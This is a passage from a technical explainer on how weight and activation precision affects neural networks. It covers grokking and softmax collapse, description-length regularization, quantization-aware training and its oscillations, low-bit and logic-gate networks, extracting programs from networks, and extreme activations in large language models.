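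Nanda and colleagues used strong weight decay in their experiment. They trained with AdamW at a learning rate of η = 0.001 and a weight decay of λ = 1, which halves any part of the weights that the loss gradient does not maintain about every 690 steps. Almost none of that part would remain after 40,000 steps. With λ = 0.01, about two-thirds would remain.

### When logits outgrow floating-point precision

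Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularization. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the apparent need for weight decay to rounding errors in the calculation of the loss.

The usual loss for choosing among several answers begins with the softmax, which turns the logits z into probabilities:

```
probability of answer i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )
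```

The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves the 1 unchanged. When the correct logit leads every other logit by about 16, the computer therefore loses the smaller terms and calculates a probability of exactly 1. The loss and the gradient for the correct logit then become zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. It occurs at a lead of about 7 in 16-bit arithmetic and 36 in 64-bit arithmetic.

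A network can reach such leads without learning anything new. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, raising every weight by 10% multiplies the logits by 1.1³, or about 1.33. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but the loss falls if all the training answers are already correct. Prieto and colleagues found that, after the networks had fitted their training data, the updates aligned closely with this scaling direction, with a cosine similarity that reached 0.9 in the output layers.

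They then trained small networks without weight decay at several levels of precision. Test accuracy stopped improving when softmax collapse began, and this happened earlier in 32-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit. It also happened earlier with less training data, sometimes before test accuracy had improved at all.

Two changes to training allowed networks to generalize without decay. StableMax replaces e^z in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

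```
s(z) = z + 1          if z ≥ 0
s(z) = 1 / (1 − z)    if z < 0
```

For logits of 20 and -20, the two terms differ by a factor of 441 instead of e⁴⁰, so the smaller one survives the addition. Networks trained with StableMax grokked while their weight norms rose substantially. The other change, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that only rescales the weights:

```
θ ← θ − η·( g − (θ·g / θ·θ)·θ )
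```

With ⊥Grad, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on a modular arithmetic task within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

Weight decay is therefore not necessary for grokking on these tasks. It works because it pulls the weights back along the direction in which they would otherwise grow. Its strength also matters, since a network trained with a decay strength of 8 failed to generalize fully. Prieto and colleagues also explain that an L1 penalty can fail because it pulls all weights towards zero with the same force, while scaling enlarges big weights more than small ones.

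Weight decay may not be necessary for the circular mechanism. Prieto and colleagues found that the output layer of a network trained with StableMax and without decay used a similarly small set of frequencies. They call this evidence "very superficial", and it covers only one layer's weights, whereas Nanda and colleagues traced the whole computation.

### Charging for bits

Instead of penalising the size of weights, training can penalise the information needed to write them down. The minimum description length (MDL) principle selects the network H that minimises

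```
|H| + |D:H|
```

|H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the data D with its help. The second term is the usual cross-entropy loss, added up over the data and measured in bits. Memorizing an accident of the training set reduces |D:H| a little, but the weights that store it increase |H|, usually by more.

The result depends on how the weights are encoded. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by the numerator and denominator as whole numbers. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) uses the same code and gives worked examples. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, is encoded as three ones to give the number of digits, then a zero, then 101. A number with b binary digits therefore takes 2b + 1 bits.

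| Weight | As a fraction | Squared weight | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 0.0005 | 57 |
| 0.859375 | 55/64 | 0.74 | 29 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 16,129 | 19 |

The L2 penalty is smaller for 0.02234 than for 0.1, but the fraction code needs more than four times as many bits for 0.02234. The number in the fourth row stored the stack 1, 0, 1 in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. If it were a weight, it would have a smaller L2 penalty than 1 but need four times as many bits.

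The code penalizes cancellation between whole numbers only lightly, because description length grows with the number of digits. The weights 101 and 100 take 38 bits together, and 1,000,001 and 1,000,000 take only 90. The weights in Jane Street's byte test are 1, -2 and 1, which take 7, 9 and 7 bits, so a penalty on description length would do little to remove the test. Yet changing the middle weight by 1% breaks it, so a network with a short description does not necessarily tolerate noise.

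### Six formal languages

Abudy and colleagues tested the objective on recurrent networks that predict the next symbol in a string. Their six languages were:

- some a's followed by the same number of b's (aⁿbⁿ);
- equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order;
- correctly nested parentheses (Dyck-1);
- correctly nested brackets of two kinds (Dyck-2);
- nested sums such as ((1+1)+1);
- a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

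Each experiment started with a network that already solved the task, to test whether the objective would preserve it. Abudy and colleagues built two of these networks by hand, one for the sums and one for the English fragment. Three came from earlier work, and the Dyck-1 network came from a search under MDL.

The objective is not differentiable, because a tiny change to a weight can turn 1/10 into a long fraction and make |H| jump. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly picks two networks from a population, discards the one with the worse score and adds a randomly altered copy of the better one. In one experiment the algorithm could change the weights, connections and units, and in another it could change only the weights and biases.

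The table gives the results for Dyck-1. The test gap is the percentage by which the network's cross-entropy on test strings exceeds the best possible value.

| Penalty | Bits, any change allowed | Test gap | Bits, weights only | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 113 | 0.1% | 113 | 0.1% |
| L1 | 753 | 7.5% | 259 | 1.1% |
| L2 | 1,140 | 10.7% | 408 | 1.2% |
| None, with a size limit | 353 | 15.1% | 355 | 1.3% |

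When the search could add units and connections, the networks selected under L1 and L2 became much larger and fitted the training strings better than the true grammar does, a sign of overfitting. With a fixed architecture, the gaps were much smaller. Most of MDL's advantage on this language therefore came from preventing unnecessary growth.

The results for aⁿbⁿ show more directly that smaller weights can take more bits to describe. When only the weights could change, the L2 search reduced the sum of squared weights from 15 to 4.4, but the extra digits increased the description from 139 to 268 bits. The test gap was still only 0.1%, so the network was not noticeably less accurate.

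A starting network that came from an MDL search gives MDL an advantage, so the two hand-built networks are a fairer test. For the sums, with all changes allowed, MDL cut the description from 967 to 431 bits without increasing the test loss, while L1 and L2 left gaps of 1.0% and 1.4%. For the English fragment, MDL cut the description from 870 to 414 bits and left a gap of 2.0%, compared with 12.6% for L1 and 21.0% for L2. However, the shorter English network assigned zero probability to some valid continuations, so MDL can also remove part of a correct solution.

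Gradient descent could not use the MDL objective, so Abudy and colleagues ran it on three languages with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. On Dyck-1, the gap rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1, 4.4% with L2 and 1.0% with no penalty. They tried only one penalty strength, which may have been too high. The encoded weights grew from 148 bits to about 5,000 in all three cases. Much of this increase comes from the code, because gradient descent moves a weight such as 1 to a long decimal and the code uses bits for every digit, including those that barely affect the output.

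These networks are tiny, and each search ran for up to 48 hours on about 250 processor cores. Abudy and colleagues suggest smooth approximations to the objective as one way to make it practical for larger networks. They also expect smaller networks to be easier to analyse, but they did not test this.

### A counter that depends on large weights

For aⁿbⁿ, a network must count the a's and then subtract the b's. Lan and colleagues built an LSTM by hand that does this correctly for strings of any length. Its memory c changes according to

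```
new c = f·c + i·g
```

where g is +1 for an a and -1 for a b. The gates f and i are logistic units that control how much of the old value and the new input to keep. For an exact count, both gates must be 1. If the input to f is 5, the gate is 0.9933, and after 100 steps only 51% of an earlier count remains. With an input of 10, about 99.5% remains. Lan and colleagues used 127, which makes the gate equal to 1 for all practical purposes.

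This network has a large weight but low fragility and a clear meaning. Changing 127 to 120 would not affect the gate, and the relevant part of c is the number of a's minus the number of b's. The value 127 is the largest whole number that fits into seven binary digits, so the fraction code needs few bits for a number of its size, but its L2 penalty is extremely large.

Lan and colleagues compared the hand-built network with LSTMs of the same size trained by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations. The best LSTM was trained on strings with at most 21 a's. It handled strings with up to 72 but failed at 73, because its count leaked slightly.

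They then evaluated the objectives on a grid of weights around each network. With λ = 1, the lowest L2 objective was about 372,000 near the hand-built network and 420 near the best trained one. The order was reversed under MDL, where the lowest values were 3,920 bits near the hand-built network and 5,880 near the trained one. The hand-built network was the minimum of its grid under MDL but not under L1 or L2.

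The reversed ranking is better evidence than the grid minimum, because almost any network with whole-number weights would look like a minimum under this code. A random move away from those weights turns them into long fractions. Lan and colleagues did not train an LSTM under MDL, so they show that the objective favours the correct network over the trained one, but not that a search would find it.

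### Noisy weights as a code

A better code would charge only for the digits that a network needs. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp proposed a method that, as Lan and colleagues summarise it, minimises the encoding length of the weights together with the prediction error. It treats each weight as a value with Gaussian noise around it. If the weight has mean w and noise of standard deviation s, and the sender and receiver expect weights spread around zero with standard deviation S, the cost in bits is

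```
cost = log₂(S/s) + (w² + s² − S²) / (2·S²·ln 2)
```

For w = 0.5 and S = 1, describing a weight takes 2.8 bits if it tolerates noise of 0.1, and 6.1 bits if it tolerates only 0.01. Each additional decimal digit of precision adds about 3.3 bits. The formula's w² term is ordinary weight decay, so weight decay alone penalizes a weight's size but not the precision it requires.

Training can also set the noise level s. More noise reduces the number of bits needed to describe the weight but raises the loss by about s²h/2, where h is the curvature of the total training loss along that weight. When S is large, the two effects balance at s = 1/√h. Quadrupling the curvature therefore halves the best noise level and adds one bit to the weight's description. This is an exact form of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument that flat minima need fewer bits.

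Counting the bits of precision that the weights need also avoids the rescaling problem that affects ordinary measures of flatness. In the one-unit network y = v·ReLU(u·x), changing u from 1 to 10 and v from 1 to 0.1 makes the curvature along u a hundred times smaller and the curvature along v a hundred times larger. u then needs 3.3 fewer bits and v needs 3.3 more, so the total stays the same.

For the one-layer cancelling pair, the precision term does not depend on K, just as the effect of additive noise did not, so only the w² term penalises the larger pair. A noisy-weight code thus penalises weights that must be specified precisely through its precision term, and large useless weights through its w² term.

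### Compressibility in larger models

Curvature gives a poor estimate of description length when changing some combination of weights has no effect at all. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, replace it with a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings whose predictions differ from the target by at most ε, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The larger this volume, the less precisely one has to specify the weights, so the code length is

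```
log( total volume / V(ε) )
```

Singular learning theory, which studies models with such redundant weights, shows that V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^ℓ, where ℓ is the learning coefficient. With n training examples, the sensible tolerance is proportional to 1/n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, at this tolerance, a code exists whose excess length over the ideal encoding grows as ℓ·log n, apart from smaller terms.

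The coefficient ℓ measures roughly how many combinations of weights matter, with each ordinary one contributing 1/2. Two weights that both matter give ℓ = 1, so with a million examples the leading term is about 20 bits. In the one-layer cancelling pair, only w₁ - w₂ matters, so ℓ = 1/2 and the leading term is about 10 bits. The value of K makes no difference, so this form of description length does not penalise a useless cancellation.

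Urdshals and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many stages of training, they estimated the coefficient near the current weights and measured how far they could compress the model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger coefficients were generally harder to compress. For quantization, the number of bits required was linearly related to the estimated coefficient over a large part of training.

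Nobody knows the true coefficients of large transformers, so each measurement is a check on the other. The Pythia models were also trained without a penalty on bits, so they don't show what such a penalty would do at that scale.

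## Training with quantized weights and activations

A penalty on description length makes extra digits costly. Quantization removes them, because it allows each weight or activation only a small set of values. Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, use the standard uniform quantizer:

```
ŵ = s · clip( round(w/s), n, p )
```

Here s, the scale factor, is the gap between neighbouring permitted values. The clip function replaces numbers below n with n and numbers above p with p. With three bits, n is -4 and p is 3, so if s = 0.25 the permitted values run from -1 to 0.75 in steps of 0.25. The same formula rounds activations.

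In quantization-aware training, a network computes with rounded weights while it is still learning, rather than being rounded only once it is finished, so it can adapt to the rounding. The training program also keeps an unrounded copy of each weight, called the latent weight, because most updates are too small to move a weight from one permitted value to the next.

Because of rounding, a small change in w usually leaves ŵ unchanged, so the true gradient with respect to w is almost always zero. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which treats the slope of the rounding function as 1 inside the permitted range and 0 outside it.

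Take a single weight with s = 0.25 and a step size of 0.1. The output is ŵ·x with x = 1, the target is 0.7 and the loss is half the squared error. If the latent weight starts at 0.603, one training step goes as follows:

1. Dividing 0.603 by s gives 2.412, which rounds to 2, so the network uses ŵ = 0.5.
2. The error is 0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2. With x = 1, this is also the gradient for ŵ.
3. The straight-through estimator assigns the same gradient, -0.2, to w.
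4. The latent weight moves to 0.603 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.623.

The network still uses 0.5, because 0.623 is just below the rounding threshold at 0.625. The next step takes w to 0.643, and ŵ jumps to 0.75.

### Weights that never settle

At ŵ = 0.75 the error is +0.05, so the latent weight now falls by 0.005 per step. It passes through 0.638, 0.633 and 0.628 to 0.623, where ŵ drops back to 0.5 and the cycle starts again. The rounded weight spends one step in five at 0.5 and the other four at 0.75, so it averages exactly 0.7, the value missing from the grid. A smaller step size shrinks the swings of w, but ŵ flips just as often.

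*Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) traces the problem to the same cause using an even simpler task, finding the whole number closest to 0.7. The estimated gradient is zero only at 0.7, which is not a whole number, so training never converges. In a second example, with two weights, the gradient of one weight becomes much noisier when the other flips.

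Nagel and colleagues measured these oscillations in MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, with 3-bit weights. At the end of training, 4.9% of the weights were reversing direction more often than about once in 200 steps, and accuracy was 65.0%. Recalculating the averages that batch normalization collects during training raised accuracy to 69.5%, so most of the accuracy loss came from averages that no longer matched the weights. Freezing each weight once it oscillated too often reduced the share of oscillating weights to 0.04% and raised accuracy to 70.3%.

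Oscillation is still a problem in current work. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) found it in language models trained with 4-bit numbers. As the step size approached zero, the latent weights converged but many rounded weights kept changing. *Oscillation-Reduced MXFP4 Training for Vision Transformers* (2025) uses a running average of the latent weight to choose between the two nearest permitted values, so briefly crossing the threshold does not change the choice. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) adapts its remedy from TetraJet-v2.

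Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, argue that oscillation can help. They added a term to ordinary training that makes weights oscillate. At three or more bits, the resulting networks matched quantization-aware training, and they stayed close to full-precision accuracy at bit widths above the one targeted in training. This makes sense if a weight flipping between two grid values acts like noise one grid step in size. The network then has to work with either value, and freezing the weight would remove that pressure.

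### Why rounding differs from noise

Unless a weight is oscillating, low-bit rounding gives it the same error every time, and the other weights can adjust to that error. The network therefore has to work at only one particular setting of its weights, whereas weight noise samples a whole neighbourhood of settings. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers treat low-bit rounding as noise that regularizes the network, but for fragile solutions this comparison is misleading.

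The cancelling pair of 101 and 100 gave the wrong output on a grid scaled to the largest weight but the exact output on a grid of whole numbers. Quantization-aware training can move from the first grid to the second by adjusting the scale factor, which Nagel and colleagues also trained in their networks. The output would then be correct, but it would still depend on the two weights cancelling.

A low bit width limits how large cancelling terms can be compared with their difference. The largest two weights that differ by one step are 127 and 126 steps with eight bits, but only 7 and 6 with four bits. Ternary weights can only be -1, 0 or +1 step, so the largest such pair is 1 and 0, which involves no cancellation.

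Ternary weights can still cancel in larger groups. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) writes the output of a ternary unit as

```
output = (sum of inputs with weight +1) − (sum of inputs with weight −1)
```

If 101 inputs equal to x have weight +1 and another 100 such inputs have weight -1, the unit again subtracts 100x from 101x. Low precision therefore doesn't prevent the cancellation, but it raises the number of connections required from two to 201. Not every subtraction is a defect, since the error-free version of M(2,2) also has ternary weights and works by subtracting one input from the other.

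### Where precision hides

A network described as ternary or 4-bit usually contains some numbers stored at higher precision. *BitHEP* (2025) applies BitNet, a ternary design originally made for language models, to particle physics. Each layer has ternary weights, 8-bit inputs and one floating-point scale factor for the weights. A single scale factor cannot store much information, but it can make a whole layer's output extremely large or small.

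Some layers are rounded less than others, or not at all. Nagel and colleagues kept the first and last layers at eight bits and did not round the inputs to normalization layers. The unrounded inputs matter because normalization can magnify tiny differences, as it did in the transformers trained on PARITY. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), which re-examines very small ternary language models, keeps 11–22% of its transformers' parameters in full precision. If those parameters take 32 bits each and a ternary weight takes about 1.6, they account for 71–85% of the bits in the model.

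Biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums, often stay unrounded too. Whether this matters depends on the unit. If a unit outputs only the sign of its total, and its n inputs and n weights are all -1 or +1, the weighted sum can take only n + 1 values. Changing the bias then affects the output only if it changes the sign of the total for at least one of those values. An active ReLU unit, by contrast, outputs the weighted sum plus the bias, so the bias reaches the next layer at full precision.

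The accumulator, the register in which hardware adds up a unit's inputs, also needs extra bits. A sum of 1,024 products of ternary weights and 8-bit activations can reach 130,048, which takes 18 bits including the sign. Large terms can therefore cancel exactly before the result is rounded to eight bits.

Several coarse units can jointly encode one precise value. In *Implementation and Evaluation of BitNet Inference on a CGLA by Signed-Int4 Instructions*, Ando and Nakashima (2026) do this in hardware by splitting each 8-bit activation into two 4-bit pieces. For example, 100 becomes 6 and 4, because 100 = 16 × 6 + 4. A network could do the same with two 4-bit units if their outgoing weights had a ratio of 16 to 1.

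*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs transformers with ternary weights and activations in its proofs. Groups of units in these transformers represent positions, machine states and symbols in binary. A position such as 1,000 needs ten units, but each unit only has to represent one of two values. Spreading a number across units this way keeps its precision while removing its sensitivity to small activation noise. It may not make the network easier to interpret, because a reader first has to find out which units belong together.

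Rounding can also test whether a network relies on the precise values of its activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) replaces each unit's activation with the closer of two levels and measures the effect on the loss. If the loss barely changes, an explanation of the unit only has to cover when it is on, not how strongly.

### A digital-to-analogue converter with 422 parameters

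The binary-addition network in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* relies on precise values inside its weighted sums. It takes the bits of two 8-bit numbers, coded as -1 and +1, and outputs the eight bits of their sum, dropping any ninth bit. Its creator, Primozic, expected it to learn a circuit of logic gates that adds one pair of bits at a time and carries to the next. He thought this might take at least eight layers, because a carry can travel through all eight bits, as in 11111111 + 00000001.

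He started with five layers and several thousand parameters, then kept removing layers and units. The smallest network that still learned the task perfectly had three layers, with 12, 10 and 8 units. The first layer used an activation function of his own design, shaped like one period of a flattened sine wave, and the others used tanh. The network was correct on all 32,385 test pairs. (Two 8-bit numbers form 65,536 ordered pairs. The smaller figure is the number of ways to choose two different numbers from 255, so the test probably covered most combinations in one order only.)

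The weights made no sense at first, but many were close to values such as 0, 1, 0.5 or -0.25. Primozic rounded any parameter within a threshold of such a value, trained the network further to let it adjust, and repeated this until the network reached a perfect solution again. The table gives the weights that three of the 12 first-layer units then applied to the lowest five bits of the first number.

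| Bit | Unit 7 | Unit 8 | Unit 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.408 | 0.25 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.821 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1.649 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | -0.046 | 1.056 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | -1 |

Within each run, the weight doubles from one bit to the next, as in a digital-to-analogue converter, the circuit that turns a sound file into a voltage. The second number's bits have almost the same weights, except that in several units the signs differ at the top of the run. One unit can therefore add the two numbers and convert the sum to an analogue value in a single step.

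The activation function turns this value into a wave that rises and falls as the sum increases. The bits of a binary number also alternate as one counts up, with the lowest changing at every step, the next at every second step, and so on. A wave with the right period can therefore track an output bit without carrying. The later layers combine waves from several units, and tanh flattens them towards -1 and +1.

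If the largest weight is 1, a converter for all eight bits needs a smallest weight of 1/128, or about 0.008. In steps of 1/128, its weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. A signed 8-bit grid runs from -128 to 127, so it can represent these weights exactly if they are negative but needs a ninth bit if they are positive. Replacing the weight of 128 with 127 would give the inputs 127 and 128 the same analogue value.

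Primozic's network needs less precision because it divides the work among its units. The longest clear runs cover six bits, for which the smallest weight would ideally be 1/32 (the smallest trained weights are about 0.027). Representing such weights takes six or seven bits, depending on the sign of the largest weight. These figures assume a grid that contains the powers of two. On an arbitrary grid, the rounding errors of all 16 weights can add up, and a full converter would need about three more bits to keep neighbouring sums distinct.

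Rounding the activations would not remove the converter. The sum of two 8-bit numbers can take 511 values, but it exists only inside the unit, before the unit applies its activation function.

It is less clear how much of the structure came from rounding. The doubling was probably there already. All the round values in the table are zero or powers of two, so rounding could have produced the pattern in unit 8, but the weights in unit 7 double almost exactly even though only the zeros are on the grid. When Primozic retrained the network with a sine function in the first layer, it worked in much the same way, with weights that were fractions of π. This suggests the activation function determines the size of the weights.

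About two-thirds of the first layer's 192 weights ended up exactly on a round value, and more than half of those were zero. Some of the zeroed connections may have carried small useful values that the network learned to do without. Primozic did not report a comparison run without rounding, so the number is unknown.

### When the number format does the computing

Rounding is itself a function with steps in it, and a network can use those steps. The clearest case is OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017). A linear network has no activation functions, so in exact arithmetic any number of layers is equivalent to one. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic this is not quite true. The smallest positive number with full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, about 10⁻³⁸, and the software in the experiment replaced most results below it with zero. Writing m for this number, the order of addition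 then matters:

```
(2.5m − 1.6m) + m  =  0 + m      =  m
(−1.6m + m) + 2.5m =  0 + 2.5m   =  2.5m          exact answer: 1.9m
```

OpenAI trained a linear network with three layers of weights to recognise handwritten digits, scaling the hidden values down until floating-point rounding near zero made the network nonlinear. Ordinary gradient descent could not exploit this nonlinearity, because the software calculates gradients as if the arithmetic were exact. Gradient descent reached 92% accuracy on test images, while evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and measure the results, reached 96.7%.

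A program equivalent to this network has to include the number format, because the product of the three weight matrices, which would completely describe a linear network, doesn't correctly describe this one. The solution is also extremely fragile. Activation noise of 10⁻³⁰ would swamp the signal, and hardware that handles tiny numbers differently might also destroy it.

Low-precision training makes such steps large and easy to reach. With rounding to whole numbers, 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0 if the rounding comes before the addition and 1 if it comes after. In quantization-aware training, the straight-through gradient leaves out these steps but the loss reflects them, so a network could learn to depend on them.

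### Turning recurrent networks into integer programs

Rounding can also come after training, as a way to read the network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that converts small recurrent networks into Python programs. It works in four stages:

1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task with 100% test accuracy.
2. It rewrites the network in a simpler but equivalent form, then rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of a whole number.
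3. It looks for whole numbers or bits behind the hidden states. Values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the resulting table of states.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded tasks that their networks could not learn, so in the other 30, MIPS failed to extract a correct program from a network that had learned the task. Some networks, such as those for finding the most common digit, used continuous values that do not correspond to whole numbers. In others, noise or curvature in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it.

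For binary addition, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The extracted program used the carrying method that Primozic had expected his network to learn. The networks probably differed because of their architectures, since a recurrent network reads one pair of bits at a time and only has to remember the carry, whereas Primozic's network received all 16 bits at once. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that their program adds binary numbers of any length.

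A program can use only whole numbers and still be hard to read. Two versions of the extracted code for summing the last five inputs use only integers and give the same results. One initially sets its variables to 198, -11, -3, 483 and 0, and updates them with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. The other starts with five zeros, shifts each input along by one place and adds up the five. The second version is clear because the simplification in stage 2 found better coordinates for the hidden states.

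Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extended program extraction to transformers by making the wiring discrete. During training, each component gradually commits to reading a few specific variables, but its coefficients remain ordinary real numbers. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, and the method also handled five tasks with continuous values. For the parity of the last two bits, the raw program was

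```
V3     = ((V1 − 0.41)·((V0 − 0.41)·3.57)) − 0.61
output = −0.56·V3 + 0.17·V0 + 0.10·V2 + 0.07·V1
```

V0 is the current bit, and V1 and V2 are both copies of the previous bit. The formula simplifies to a + b - 2ab, where a and b are the two bits. The unsimplified formula is hard to read but not fragile. If every coefficient is rounded to one decimal place, the output still rounds to the right answer for all four inputs.

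### Binary, ternary and logic-gate networks

Low precision alone does not appear to make networks readable. Even binary networks, whose weights and activations are all -1 or +1, have a reputation for being hard to understand, as the title of *Eventizing Traditionally Opaque Binary Neural Networks as 1-safe Petri net Models* (2026) indicates. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) points out that work on binary and ternary weights mostly aims at efficiency and provides no way to extract formulas. Its method pushes weights towards -1, 0 and +1 so that each unit corresponds to a logical operation.

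The number of inputs matters more than the number of bits. A unit with binary inputs is always equivalent to a truth table, but that table has 8 rows for three inputs and about 18 billion billion for 64. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) describes an earlier design, LogicNets, that keeps these tables small by giving each low-bit unit only a few inputs.

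Logic-gate networks limit each unit to two inputs. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains that during training, each unit computes a weighted mixture of all 16 possible two-input gates, using smooth versions such as a·b for AND. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) calls the result a human-readable formula. This describes its form, and a formula with thousands of gates may still be too hard to follow. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) says that such networks are difficult to train.

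*Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026) shows how many different gates a ternary network can use. A gate with two three-valued inputs and a three-valued output has 19,683 possible truth tables. The trained networks used 8,987 of them at the smallest scale and 14,375 at the largest. The most common gates resembled familiar ones such as AND and OR, but a full description of a network would still have to define thousands of others.

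Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, obtain simple gates by demanding a safety margin. Each unit outputs the sign of its weighted sum, and that sum must stay at least a distance μ from zero on every training example. If a unit has m inputs, its squared weights must add up to m, and the margin is

```
μ = √(m/3)
```

With 33 inputs, the margin is 3.32. A unit that copies one input has a weight of 5.74 and meets it easily. Three equal weights of 3.32 meet it exactly, because the sum of three ±1 values always has a magnitude of at least 1. Five equal weights would be 2.57 each, and the weighted sum could have a magnitude of only 2.57, which is too small. The margin therefore leaves only units that copy one input or take a majority vote of three, if training covers every combination of the relevant inputs. A majority vote with one input held constant works as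 AND or OR.

Elser and Lal replaced gradient descent with an algorithm that searches for weights satisfying all these constraints at once. They tested it on data from random five-layer circuits with 32 input bits. With more than 256 examples, accuracy on new inputs approached 100%, while conventional networks trained by gradient descent showed no sign of doing so. The conventional networks differed in both their units and their training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin.

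The first layer's weights clustered near the predicted 5.74 and 3.32, but weights across the whole network varied more. Elser and Lal attribute this to duplicate units. If two units in one layer always have the same value, a gate in the next layer can take 30% of its input from one and 70% from the other without changing its output. The gate is still a simple majority vote, but a reader can recognise it only by noticing that the two units are copies.

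## Extreme magnitudes in large language models

Rounding values to a shared scale works best when they have similar sizes, but in large language models they often don't. A transformer passes a list of activations from layer to layer for each token (a word or part of a word), and researchers call each place in that list a channel. A few channels hold values tens or even thousands of times as large as the rest.

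These extreme values take two main forms. An outlier feature is a channel that is large for many tokens. *QUIK* (2023) describes channels up to 100 times as large as the others, whose positions within each layer stay the same across datasets. A massive activation is an extreme value at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values up to 100,000 times larger than the others. It defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in just two channels, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text, so they act as constants.

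Such values make simple rounding very inaccurate. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, trained BERT-base, a model with 109 million parameters that fills in missing words. Its largest activations averaged 735. With 256 levels covering the range from 0 to 735, any value below 1.4 rounds to zero. Rounding weights and activations to eight bits raised the model's perplexity from 4.5 to about 1,300. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Extreme values can also exceed the range of a number format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded the 16-bit maximum of about 65,500 and became infinities.

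Outlier features depend partly on the choice of coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a trained model's activations and adjusts the weights to match, which removes the outlier features without changing the output. For example, if one channel out of 4,096 holds 1,000 and the rest hold zero, a suitable rotation gives every channel a magnitude of about 15.6. The vector's norm stays the same, but a single large channel no longer widens the quantization range.

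### Attention heads with nothing to add

Bondarenko and colleagues trace the outliers to a limitation of attention. For each token, an attention head assigns a weight to every token it can see, with a softmax making the weights sum to 1. It then adds the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors to the current token's activations. Sometimes a head has nothing useful to add, but it still has to distribute all of its weight. They propose that training gets around this as follows:

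1. The head puts almost all its weight on tokens with little information, such as commas, full stops or the marker between two sentences. These tokens have small value vectors, so the head adds almost nothing. A token that attracts attention in this way is called an attention sink.
2. To leave almost no weight for the other tokens, the sink's score has to be far above theirs. With 127 other tokens, a lead of 9.4 leaves them 1% of the weight between them, and a lead of 14.1 leaves 0.01%.
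3. Layer normalization shrinks large values before they reach the head. The previous layer therefore has to produce an extreme value to create a big enough lead.
4. A softmax weight never reaches exactly zero, so the gradient keeps pushing the lead, and with it the outlier, higher.

In the late layers of BERT, more than 97% of the outliers occurred at such uninformative tokens.

Models that read from left to right mostly use the first token as the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed the process through the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, create the massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the output in an affected channel is approximately

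```
λ·(s·h)²
```

where h is the block's normalized input, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. Only tokens whose input points along s receive an extreme value. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks before this point apply the same linear map to it in every prompt, and that map turns it towards s. In the seven models they tested, over 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first.

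The next normalization turns the extreme value into something the attention heads can use. Suppose a token has 4,096 channels, all holding 1 except for one spike:

| Spike before normalization | Spike after | Other channels after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.9 | 0.54 |
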